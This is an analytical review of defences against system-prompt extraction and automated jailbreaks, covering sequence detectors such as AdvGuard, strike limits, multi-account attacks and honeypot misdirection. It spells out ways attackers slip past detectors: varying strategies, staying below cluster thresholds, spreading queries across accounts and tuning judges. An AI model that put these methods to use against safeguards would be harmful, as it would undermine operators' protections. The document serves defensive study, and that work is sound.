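Each query links to at most one earlier query, so a cluster of m queries has m − 1 links. The score therefore rises when the user sends more related queries and when those queries are more alike.

Next, AdvGuard checks whether the highest score is unusual for the session. It uses Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, which measures how far the largest value lies above the average in units of the standard deviation:

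G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a session has seven small clusters, with scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6, and one large cluster of 31 related queries. The large cluster has an average similarity of 0.7, so it scores 30 × 0.7 = 21. G is then about 2.5, which is above the cutoff of about 2.2 for eight clusters at the 1% significance level that AdvGuard uses, so the large cluster counts as an outlier.

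This test can miss two large values when they occur together, a known weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the cluster that scored 1.6 were instead a harmless conversation scoring 21, G would fall to about 1.6 and neither large cluster would count as an outlier. The test also needs at least three clusters, so it can't flag a session that consists only of one long attack. Nayan and colleagues don't explain how AdvGuard handles that case.

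A large cluster isn't proof of an attack, since someone who asks for ten revisions of the same letter also produces one. AdvGuard therefore converts each outlier into a "line graph", in which every link becomes a point, and two points are connected if the original links shared a query. It then passes the line graph to a graph convolutional network, a neural network that learns from the pattern of connections in a graph. Suppose a cluster has four equally strong links. If each query resembles the one before it, the links form a chain, and the line graph is a chain of four points. If four queries all resemble the same query, the links form a star, and in the line graph all four points are connected to one another. Both clusters have the same score, but the network can tell them apart.

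The network receives only these connections and the strength of each similarity, not the words of the queries, so it has to recognise extraction from how the queries relate to each other. Its success is surprising if people revise letters in much the same way as attackers revise queries. Nayan and colleagues support the choice by comparing the network with a simpler classifier that used the similarities but not the connections. The simpler classifier was right only 40% of the time on average, against almost 100% for the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on an evenly balanced test, so the simpler classifier may have been too weak for a useful comparison.

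If the network labels the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session. It starts these checks once a cluster contains 30 queries and repeats them every ten queries. In one of the team's tests, recall was 98% with clusters of 30 queries but 62% with clusters of ten. The whole process added about 33 milliseconds per query.

### What AdvGuard caught

Nayan and colleagues shuffled attack queries together with harmless ones, using nine harmless queries for each attack. The attacks came from the 2023 study by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, from PLeak and LeakAgent, and from PromptFuzz, a tool that repeatedly alters prompt injections. The harmless queries were school maths problems, sentences from film reviews, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and the harmless part of a jailbreak collection. The table shows the lowest and highest results across these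 five kinds of harmless queries.

| | PromptGuard | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2023 queries | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| Recall, PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |
| Recall, LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
| Recall, PLeak | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| False positive rate, all attacks | 3.4–12.5% | 0.7–7.0% | 0–3.4% |

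AdvGuard's advantage over PromptGuard and LLM Guard was small against handwritten queries and large against the machine-made queries of LeakAgent and PLeak. The researchers used the two baseline detectors as released, without training them on extraction attempts. The comparison therefore shows that a specialised detector beats general ones, but not how much of the improvement comes from examining sequences.

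In a second test, the harmless traffic came from three collections of conversations between people and chatbots, where follow-up questions resemble earlier ones. AdvGuard had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate between 1.3% and 3.4%. The other two detectors caught between 85% and 90% of the attack queries. The cluster classifier also recognised nearly all attacks of types it had not been trained on, but in this test it classified complete clusters, not conversations in progress.

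Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. On its own, the single-query classifier wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless queries in WildChat, one of the three conversation collections used to test it. Adding the later stages reduced this to 3.18%. But if the classifier can refuse a query on its own, later stages can't undo that refusal, so the complete system should have at least as many false positives as its first stage. The lower rate may therefore measure the final verdict on each cluster, not how often users have harmless queries refused as they send them. Similarly, a recall of 100% presumably counts as detected every query in a cluster that AdvGuard eventually identifies, including queries the model has already answered.

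A better test for a defender is whether the prompt still leaks. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between the attacker and four models (GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). Without a defence, PLeak and LeakAgent obtained exact copies of the prompt 73–95% of the time. With AdvGuard, they obtained exact copies at most 1% of the time, and the answer contained the complete prompt 1–9% of the time. Semantic similarity to the true prompt was between 0.02 and 0.25, so there was little sign of paraphrased leaks either. PromptKeeper did about as well.

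These are strong results against two well-known attacks, but neither attack was built to get past AdvGuard. All four models are also small or old by current standards (GPT-2 dates from 2019), and all the prompts were in English. A model better at translating, summarising and following indirect requests gives an attacker more ways to word each query differently from the last.

### Why most alarms could be false

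Nayan and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. Some of these scores don't fit the stated mix of traffic. With one attack query for every nine harmless ones, a recall of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 3.4% give an F1 score of about 87%, but the paper reports 98.11%. Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a share π of all queries are attacks, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

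precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an application receives 100,000 queries a day, and one in 1,000 is an attack. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 3.4% catches all 100 attacks but also flags 3,397 of the 99,900 harmless queries, so only about 3% of the queries it flags are attacks. The table shows the same illustrative calculation for other cases, all assuming perfect recall.

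| Share of queries that are attacks | Real alarms, 3.4% false positive rate | Real alarms, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

The test used the conditions in the first row. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of the queries to a public chatbot, though companies rarely publish such figures. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a developer who wants at least half of the alarms to be real needs a false positive rate no higher than about 0.1%.

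AdvGuard flagged none of the film-review sentences. Its 3.4% rate came from maths problems, presumably because word problems are similar enough to form clusters. A developer would therefore have to measure the rate on the application's own traffic. Users of a hotel chatbot may also ask innocently what it can do or why it refused a discount. The test collections contain few such questions because their queries were not written for a particular application.

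The harm a false alarm does depends on how the defender responds. A guest can rephrase a refused question, but may book elsewhere if the whole session is cut off. Even isolated refusals add up. If every harmless query had an independent 3.4% chance of refusal, about a third of guests would have at least one query refused in a conversation of 12 queries.

### Attackers who finish before the thirtieth query

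AdvGuard's sequence analysis starts only once 30 queries form a cluster, which is too late for many of the attacks described so far. JustAsk needed fewer than five turns on average, even against models with private weights. Zheng and colleagues limited it to 20 attempts, so even its longest searches may not have produced a cluster of 30 queries. JustAsk also switches between strategies, and AdvGuard may not link a request for a translation to an appeal to authority. An attacker who varies the approach can send many more than 30 queries without creating a cluster of that size.

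Detecting such an attacker depends almost entirely on the single-query classifier. Nayan and colleagues tested it separately on five collections of extraction attempts, and it caught between 95% and 99.7% of them, with a false positive rate of at most 1.2%. But on the three conversation collections, it caught only 69%. Nayan and colleagues don't explain the gap. The collections of attacks differed, and a classifier often does better on attacks like those in its training data.

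The difference matters a great deal to a persistent attacker. Suppose each query has the same independent chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who sends three queries has a 14% chance of getting at least one through if the classifier catches 95% of attack queries, and a 67% chance if it catches 69%. These aren't the chances of a leak, because a query that gets through may still fail to extract the prompt. Until a cluster reaches 30 queries, AdvGuard refuses individual queries but leaves the session open, so the attacker can try again. Over 29 attempts, even the 95% classifier would have a 77% chance of missing at least one.

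According to the paper's overview of the design, only queries that pass the single-query classifier enter the graph. If AdvGuard works that way, refused queries don't count towards the 30. An attacker could then make hundreds of obvious attempts that the sequence detector would not register, although a person reading the log would recognise the attack at once. Counting refused queries as well would close this gap with almost no overhead.

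### Counting strikes

Many services already use a cruder defence, a rate limit, which caps the number of queries a user may send in a given period without judging their content. At 20 queries an hour, the roughly 100 queries that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito allowed themselves in 2023 would take five hours instead of a few minutes. That delay would rarely stop an attacker. A limit low enough to stop JustAsk's average attack would also stop normal use, since conversations in the WildChat collection average more than 12 turns.

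A strike system counts only suspicious queries and bans the account after a fixed number of them. Suppose each attempt leaks the prompt with probability p and gets flagged with probability f, and the detector acts before the model answers, so no attempt does both. The remaining attempts neither leak nor get flagged, and the attacker can ignore them. Among attempts that do one or the other, the share that get flagged is f/(p + f). The ban comes in time only if the first k of these are all flags, so

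P(leak before the k-th flag) = 1 − (f / (p + f))ᵏ

With p = 1%, f = 90% and a ban at the third flag, the attacker has about a 3.3% chance of getting the prompt. Without a ban, the same attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. The next table is also illustrative and keeps p at 1% and k at 3.

| Share of attempts flagged | Chance of a leak before the ban |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
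| 10% | 25% |

A detector that misses half of all attempts is nearly useless against a persistent attacker if it only blocks individual queries, but it can end most attacks early if each detection counts as a strike. The formula assumes that p and f stay constant, but an adaptive attacker can raise p, and can lower f by learning from each refusal which kinds of query to avoid.

### Evidence from a password game

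The best evidence on session blocking comes from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a password hidden in its system prompt, and each level adds stronger defences. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Players had to enter the correct password to advance, so the researchers knew which attacks had succeeded without judging the model's answers. However, a password is easier to extract than a long list of instructions, because it is only one word and a player can guess it from a rhyme or a hint.

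The hardest level combined three defences: a long protective prompt, a check for forbidden words, and a second call to the model to judge whether the conversation had revealed the password. Players who beat this level in the general chatbot setting needed 42 attempts on average against GPT-3.5 and 87 against GPT-4. A defender would therefore have had many chances to detect them before they succeeded.

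To measure the value of those alarms, Pfister and colleagues selected successful attack sessions in which no defence had flagged the final query. They ran all the queries in each session through the defences again and counted the flags. Closing a session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

That figure probably overstates the benefit against an attacker who knows about the rule. The players had little reason to avoid flags, because refusals carried no penalty. Under a three-strike rule, they might have planned each attempt more carefully or tested their ideas on a similar model first. The other 25% won with fewer than three flags, so the rule would not have stopped them.

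### What session blocking costs ordinary users

Pfister and colleagues estimated how often the combined defence wrongly flags harmless queries by testing it on two sets. The first was a random sample of 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests. The second was 60 requests they wrote to be borderline, such as a question about protecting passwords or a request to encode a clue for a treasure hunt. With GPT-4, the defence flagged 1.9% of the ordinary requests and 26.3% of the borderline ones, partly because its word check blocked any message containing "password" or "secret".

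The researchers then worked out how often a user would complete a session. If a user sends L queries and the defence independently flags each with probability g, the chance of staying below the limit of T flags is

P(session continues) = Σ C(L, k) gᵏ (1 − g)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of L. For an illustrative session of ten queries and a limit of three flags, the ordinary user's risk of a lockout is less than 0.1%. The borderline user's risk is about 51%. A strike system therefore hardly affects most people, but it could make an application unusable for those whose legitimate work happens to resemble an attack. The independence assumption hides some of this, since real users tend to stay on one subject, and someone whose first question triggers a flag is more likely to trigger another.

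To choose the limit, Pfister and colleagues combine the two effects into one number:

V = (1 − λ) × (share of attackers who fail) + λ × (share of user sessions that continue)

The weight λ represents how much the developer cares about usability. With λ = 0.4 and borderline users, the best limit was two flags. A developer who cares more about usability would set a higher limit. The formula doesn't determine what λ should be, and a hotel whose prompt contains little more than a persona should probably accept some leaks rather than lock out paying guests.

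Strikes also have to expire. At the 3.4% false positive rate from the AdvGuard tests, a user who sends 100 harmless queries over several months would have about a 66% chance of collecting three strikes. Resetting the count every day largely solves this, but a patient attacker can stop at two strikes and return the next day. AdvGuard has the same difficulty because it clears its graph at regular intervals, for example every 24 hours. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves an opening for slow attacks, but argue that an attacker would have to build up the same suspicious pattern again after each reset. However, the attacker keeps everything learned so far. Someone who sends 29 related queries a day could send 870 in a month without a cluster ever reaching the size at which the sequence analysis begins.

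### When one attacker has many accounts

A ban applies to an account, so a banned attacker can open another. In the strike calculation above, one account gave the attacker a 3.3% chance of success. If the attacker uses 100 accounts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one obtains the prompt is 1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The attacker needs 21 accounts for even odds, or 12 if the detector flags 50% of attempts instead of 90%.

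Nayan and colleagues did not test attackers who spread their queries over several identities, and say only that doing so makes an attack less efficient. It does add some work, but an attacker could send the same queries, 20 from each account, and combine the answers afterwards. AdvGuard would build a separate, small graph for each session.

Attackers already operate on this scale when the potential gain is large enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

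Anthropic still traced the campaigns through shared payment methods, internet addresses, coordinated timing and very large numbers of similar prompts, and has built tools to find accounts that act together. Some of these clues would also expose a person who extracts system prompts through several accounts. But the campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges, whereas someone extracting a single prompt might need 50. That leaves far less data for statistical analysis, and the attack may be over before anyone looks.

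Rate limits and bans have similar problems with other attacks. *Chatter Attack* (2026) examines queries that waste a provider's money by making a model reason for as long as possible. The attacker sends them no faster than an ordinary user would, so per-user limits don't block them. Bans came only after the model had done the expensive reasoning, and using several accounts largely restored the attack's original effect. Both problems apply to prompt extraction, because it needs few queries and a ban can't take back an answer the attacker has already received.

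### Linking accounts by what they ask

A service that can't recognise the attacker could still try to recognise the attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for AI agents whose operators spread a harmful task over many accounts. For each new request, the monitor retrieves similar requests from other accounts, and a language model judges whether they form a single attack. AdvGuard would do roughly the same if its graph covered all users instead of one session. Attacks are hard to pick out this way because honest users of the same application also send similar queries.

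*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who split a forbidden programming task into smaller requests that a service would normally answer, send these through accounts the service can't connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. Honest users make the same small requests. The service receives identical traffic whether one person or several unrelated people will read the answers, so no analysis of that traffic can distinguish the two cases.

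Whether a defence is still possible depends on how honest users behave. If they return through accounts that the service recognises, it can be stricter with new accounts and stop most attackers who try only once. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, stricter rules affect both groups equally. And once attackers can try again, the advantage disappears in either case. Suppose a task needs several pieces, the attacker's best disguise gets piece i past the detector with probability rᵢ, and the attacker may try each piece R times. Then the chance of obtaining all of them is

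V = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ]

This applies the formula for repeated attempts to each piece. If there are five pieces and each try has a 50% chance, an attacker recovers all five 3% of the time with one try per piece and 99.5% of the time with ten.

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They required each detector to refuse no more than 1% of those requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In one set of tests, two detectors held attackers to average success rates of 8.75% and 0% on the first attempt. When the attackers could retry once, both rates rose to nearly 99%. The attackers could also learn just from which requests the service refused. A learning method similar to JustAsk's raised their success to 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The defender can't learn from refusals in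 the same way, because nothing reveals whether the person refused was an attacker.

This argument applies less to direct requests for the prompt. Honest users rarely ask to see a chatbot's hidden instructions, so a single-query classifier can flag such a request even from a new account. The argument applies much more closely to output2prompt, whose queries look like normal use. An attacker could send each query from a different account, and even a monitor that covers all accounts would have no obvious way to connect them.

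Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender needs information from outside the conversation, such as reliable links between accounts, or a way to make new accounts hard to open. Requiring a verified phone number or payment details, or delaying full access for new accounts, would make the 21 accounts in the earlier calculation harder to obtain. An internal tool for a company's employees already has this protection, since each person has one login and a manager can ask about strange behaviour. On a public hotel chatbot that answers guests without a login, an attacker may only need to open a new browser window to appear as a new user.

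## Does a misleading answer work better than a refusal?

If a defender can't keep a persistent attacker out, it can still try to make each further attempt less useful. Most applications refuse to answer when they detect an attack. They could instead return a honeypot response, an answer made to look as if the attack succeeded. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) calls these approaches "detect-and-block" and "detect-and-misdirect", and argues that misdirection has a mathematical advantage when software runs the attack. The paper tested misdirection on jailbreaking, where the attacker wants harmful content, not on prompt extraction.

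### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Automated jailbreak attacks usually run in a loop. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes a prompt and sends it to the target, and an automated judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the whole conversation to write a new prompt and an assessment of how it improves on earlier ones. The loop ends when the judge scores an answer as a success or the attempts run out.

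A standard refusal is easy for the judge to recognise because models tend to refuse in the same few phrases, which even a simple program can detect. The attacker learns without extra work that the attempt failed, and can drop that approach and try another. Any answer that isn't a refusal stands out as worth a closer look.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tried to measure this effect by running PAIR against a filter that checked incoming queries. Of the attacks that succeeded, 12% had done so by the first attempt, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The table leaves out failed attacks, so these figures don't show how often PAIR succeeded overall. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the first would have produced the most successes, but the fourth did. PAIR's queries apparently improved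 between attempts, though the test can't show how much of that improvement came from refusals.

A refusal that gives reasons can help the attacker even more. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails, which approve or reject each action an AI agent proposes. In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match the landlord's notice, but an attacker has inserted a different bank account into the notice. If the guardrail explains that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge another record. If it says only that the request can't be completed, the attacker learns little, but the agent also abandons the legitimate rent change. In tests, attack success rose from 30.3% with a silent guardrail to 39.3% with handwritten rules for explaining rejections.

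### Why blocking fails in the long run

In Soosahabi and Namsani's model, the defender's detector misses a harmful answer with probability β_D. The attacker's judge also makes mistakes, and misses a real success with probability β_A. The attacker therefore verifies some of the answers the judge accepts, for example by reading them closely, but has time for only K.

The model assumes the worst case for the defender, in which every attempt would draw a harmful answer if the detector didn't step in. An attempt then succeeds if the detector misses it and the judge recognises the result, which happens with probability β_D(1 − β_A). The judge never mistakes a refusal for a success, so every answer it accepts is real and the attacker needs to verify only one. If attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives

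P(success within N attempts) = 1 − [1 − β_D(1 − β_A)]^N

This approaches 1 as N grows, however good the detector is, unless it misses nothing at all or the judge misses every success.

Suppose the detector misses 5% of harmful answers and the judge misses 10% of real successes. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

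This result holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as each one has at least some fixed chance ε > 0 of producing an answer that the judge accepts, given that all earlier attempts failed. The probability of N failures in a row is then at most (1 − ε)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. A model that refuses every version of the request doesn't meet this condition. The result shows that blocking can't guarantee safety against a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show that every such attacker will succeed.

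### How false successes crowd out real ones

Now suppose the defender replaces each refusal with a honeypot response, and the attacker's judge accepts a share γ of these as successes. Each attempt produces a real success that the judge recognises with probability β_D(1 − β_A), as before, but it also produces a false one with probability γ(1 − β_D). The share of apparent successes that are real is

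η = β_D(1 − β_A) / [β_D(1 − β_A) + γ(1 − β_D)]

More attempts produce more real successes and more false ones, so this share stays the same. If the attacker verifies K of them, each has probability η of being real, and the chance of finding at least one real success is at most

1 − (1 − η)^K

The number of attempts no longer appears in the formula, so sending more queries can't push the attacker past this limit.

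In the example above, suppose the judge accepts half of the honeypot responses. Out of 100 attempts, the detector catches 95 on average, and the judge accepts 47.5 of the honeypot responses. The detector misses the other 5, and the judge correctly accepts 4.5 of those. The attacker now has 52 apparent successes, of which 4.5, or about 9%, are real. Verifying ten of them gives the attacker about a 60% chance of finding at least one real success.

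The attacker gets as many real successes under misdirection as under blocking but doesn't know which they are. Anyone willing to verify all 52 would be back at about 99%. Misdirection forces the attacker to spend time on verification, whereas blocking only forces the attacker to send more queries.

The limit applies to a single round, but attack programs often run several, using the best answers from one round to plan the next. If the attacker verified one answer in each of ten independent rounds, the chance of success would again be about 60%. The chance depends on how many answers the attacker can verify across all rounds. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they don't model several rounds, but they expect false successes to make attackers plan later rounds badly, which would strengthen the defence.

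### How CMPE writes a misleading answer

Soosahabi and Namsani designed a method for producing honeypot responses called Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE). Each response opens with a sentence or two that sound willing to help. CMPE then takes the words of the attacker's request, removes the punctuation, adds connecting words, shuffles everything and has a small language model expand the result into about 200 words. This text stays close to the topic but shouldn't contain working instructions, because the shuffling has broken up the request. The response ends with a detailed follow-up question, as if the conversation were making progress. The judge that the researchers used for comparison gave noticeably lower scores to responses without this question.

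They also tried telling a model to write a misleading answer. They used an "abliterated" version of Llama 3, one whose refusals had been suppressed, because ordinary models often refuse to handle harmful requests. Some of its most convincing answers were actually harmful. Similarly, a model told to invent a false system prompt while the real one is in its input could reveal parts of the real one.

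To test how easily CMPE fools automated judges, the researchers took 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and paired a harmful answer to each with a CMPE response. Six judges scored every answer ten times. They missed between 1% and 21% of the harmful answers and mistook between 43% and 98% of the CMPE responses for harmful ones. The researchers had kept only harmful answers that most of the judges scored highly, so the judges would probably miss more of the disguised answers that real attacks produce.

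They put these error rates into the model for 30 pairings of a detector with an attacker's judge, assuming 100 attempts and one verification. The attacker's worst-case success was often close to 100% with blocking but never exceeded 16.5% with CMPE, which kept it below 10% in 27 of the pairings. Blocking did well in one unusual case, where Meta's Llama Guard 3 served as both detector and judge. The attacker's success was then only 0.1%, because the judge failed to recognise the answers the detector had let through.

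### Three attacks on fifty goals

The researchers then ran complete attacks with PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo. GPTFuzz is based on fuzzing, which tests software with many varied inputs. AutoDAN-Turbo discovers attack strategies and reuses them. Each attack used the same 50 AdvBench goals against two victim models, Vicuna-13B and the abliterated Llama 3. PAIR and GPTFuzz had up to 50 iterations per goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo had up to 20 longer cycles.

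Llama Guard 3 checked every answer from the victim model, and the system replaced flagged answers with either a refusal or a CMPE response. When an attack reported success with an answer that didn't come from CMPE, two other language models checked whether the answer was harmful and usable, and the researchers settled any disagreement. The table shows successes out of 50.

| Attack and victim | Claimed, blocking | Verified, blocking | Claimed, CMPE | Verified, CMPE |
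|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, abliterated Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, abliterated Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, abliterated Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Over all six combinations, the attacks achieved 41 verified successes in 300 runs against blocking and one against CMPE, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, PAIR and GPTFuzz reported more successes against CMPE than against blocking.

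But these programs stop as soon as their judge classifies a response as a success. Against Vicuna, PAIR ran for an average of 45.4 iterations with blocking and 20.4 with CMPE, because a honeypot response usually ended the search early. An attacker who read that response, saw that it was useless and restarted the program would still have had more than half of the iterations left. The near-zero success rates therefore apply to attackers who accept the judge's verdict without checking the response themselves.

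Blocking also did much better than in the model's worst case, where every query works if the detector lets the answer through. No attack achieved more than 20% verified success against blocking, even with 50 iterations per goal, so most of the attacker's queries were evidently weaker than in the worst case.

AutoDAN-Turbo behaved differently against Vicuna, reporting few successes under either defence and usually running until it used up its budget. The researchers suggest that CMPE spoiled the scores the attack uses to choose strategies, but a drop from three verified successes to none could easily be luck.

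Zhao and colleagues provide separate evidence from a similar defence called ProAct. When the protected model refuses a request, ProAct has another model write an answer that falsely appears to comply. The answer is then revised until a judge on the defender's side rates it convincing. Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attacks and four collections of harmful requests. Attack success was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, although in some of these it was already that low without ProAct.

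The results depended heavily on the attack. On the HarmBench collection, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 3%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which builds its attack over a conversation, fell only from 100% to 52% against the same model, and from 79% to 69% in another test on Llama-3-8B. ProAct acts only after the model refuses, and a gradual attack may succeed without causing a refusal.

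### When the attacker expects deception

An attacker who suspects misdirection can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani tested this by combining their six judges under different voting rules. The next table compares the most lenient and strictest rules. Its last two columns show the limit on attacker success when the detector misses 5% of harmful answers.

| Rule for accepting an answer | CMPE responses accepted | Harmful answers missed | Limit, one verification | Limit, five verifications |
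|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of six judges score above 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| Four of six judges score above 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

The trade-off they describe strongly favors the attacker. Going from the lenient rule to the strict one removes about 89% of the false successes and only about 15% of the real ones. The attacker can make up for the lost real successes by sending more queries, which are cheap.

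The researchers also adapted PAIR to the defence. They instructed its judge to give low scores to answers that sounded cooperative but contained nothing usable. When the judge first declared success, the program sent the same query three times, and at least two of the answers had to pass. Against Vicuna, this version achieved five verified successes out of 50 with blocking and two with CMPE, where standard PAIR had none. These numbers are too small to show whether CMPE still had an advantage over blocking. The judge still often mistook CMPE responses for successes, and they made up 35 of the 37 it reported.

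### The detector has to work first

Misdirection acts only on attacks that the detector catches, so it can't compensate for a poor detector. It also works only if it fools the judge. The next, illustrative table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time.

| Assumptions | Limit, one verification | Limit, five | Limit, ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 9% | 36% | 60% |
| Detector misses 1% instead of 5% | 2% | 9% | 16% |
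| Detector misses 31% instead of 5% | 45% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Judge accepts 5% of honeypot responses instead of 50% | 49% | 96% | 99.9% |

AdvGuard's single-query classifier missed 31% of attack queries in one of its tests, so a miss rate that high is realistic for prompt extraction. If each undetected query produced a real leak, an attacker facing such a detector would very likely find one by verifying five answers. If the detector missed only 1%, misleading answers would be a serious obstacle even to an attacker who verified ten.

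### Do the judge's mistakes persist?

The defence also depends on the judge repeating the same mistakes. Suppose the judge's errors in the worked example were independent between readings, and the attacker accepted only answers that passed five readings in a row. Real successes would pass 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time and honeypot responses only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, so about half of the accepted answers would be real, instead of 9%. But if the judge always passes the same kind of misleading answer, rereading doesn't help. The defence-aware PAIR variant required repeated passes and still accepted 35 CMPE responses, which suggests that many of the judge's errors recur when it rereads an answer.

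Other evidence shows that judges are easy to mislead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers to jailbreak attacks. All had passed one automated judge, yet by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Other judges often did little better than chance. *Snare* (2026) examines attackers who use an even cruder test, counting any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. With the paper's defence in place, 96% to 100% of the AutoDAN attack's "successes" were harmless. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a GPT-5 judge gave ProAct's false answers an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance.

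Judges also miss real successes, which hurts the attacker even when the defender only refuses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three chat models used as judges recognised between 6% and 65% of successes. If the judge in the worked example recognised only 6%, an attacker facing plain refusals would have about a 26% chance of identifying a success within 100 attempts, instead of 99%.

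Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, wrongly accepted 5.8% of failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. If it did as well on honeypot responses, the limit in the worked example would rise to about 49% with a single verification. But the failed answers in Mu's test were ordinary failures, not written to deceive a judge. StrongREJECT, another of the six, agreed with the human labels on about 90% of answers or more, yet versions of it accepted 63% and 74% of CMPE responses.

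JADES might be harder to fool than StrongREJECT because it breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one. CMPE's shuffled text should score badly on such a test. Many of ProAct's false answers contain strings of symbols that supposedly encode the forbidden instructions, so an attacker's program could decode a string and find that it is meaningless. The judges in the CMPE experiments also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and attackers can now use much stronger ones. The high acceptance rates therefore probably won't last once attackers design their judges with honeypot responses in mind.

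### Is verification expensive enough?

Misdirection works best when telling a real success from a false one takes a lot of effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied this in another field, using AI agents that search software for security flaws. Checking a suspected flaw cost these agents 11.1 times as much as suggesting one. When the researchers planted harmless code that looked vulnerable, agents with the same budget found 38.7–60.4% fewer real flaws. Even agents that knew there might be decoys found 37.2% fewer. The decoys were hard to rule out because each depended on a difficult mathematical problem to which only the defender had the solution.

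A honeypot response from a chatbot has no such protection. Checking all 52 apparent successes in the worked example would take less than two hours if a person spent two minutes on each. That might deter someone running thousands of attacks at once, but not a competitor who wants one valuable prompt. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that combines misleading answers with delays to try to make attackers waste more time and computing power on false leads.

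Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can check every result directly and easily, and give obtaining a key as an example. Their limit therefore doesn't apply to an access key in a system prompt, because an attacker can test the key by using it. The prompt's instructions are harder to check, though attackers can compare several answers to see whether they agree.

### The nearest test on extraction

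*Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to defend against an attack that extracts an agent's "harness", the setup that determines how it plans work, calls tools and divides tasks among other agents. The attacker adds text to an ordinary task that leads the agent to describe how it carried the task out. The defence is a permanent instruction in the agent's context to answer the legitimate part of the request correctly but invent a plausible, false account of its workings.

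Across six combinations of agent and model, the defence instruction reduced the share of the extracted description that matched the agent's real workings from 83.3% to 47.7%, while the agents' accuracy on their tasks hardly changed. In one combination the share fell from 73.9% to 28.3%, but in another only from 93.9% to 77.6%. When the team gave the harness information directly to five language models, without the agent software, the instruction reduced the average match only from 69.1% to 60.9%, and in a few cases the match rose slightly.

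These results suggest that lying can reduce extraction. They don't show that it works better than refusing, because Cui and colleagues compared their defence only with having no defence. Telling the model to refuse such requests might have worked as well or better. The test also used a single round with a fixed instruction, so it doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

### What happens to honest users

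Blocking and misdirection both apply to every query the detector flags, including harmless ones. In the earlier example of an application with 100,000 queries a day, about 97% of the flagged queries were harmless, so under detect-and-misdirect, nearly all the misleading answers would go to honest users. A hotel guest who gets an invented discount policy instead of a refusal may believe it and book on that basis.

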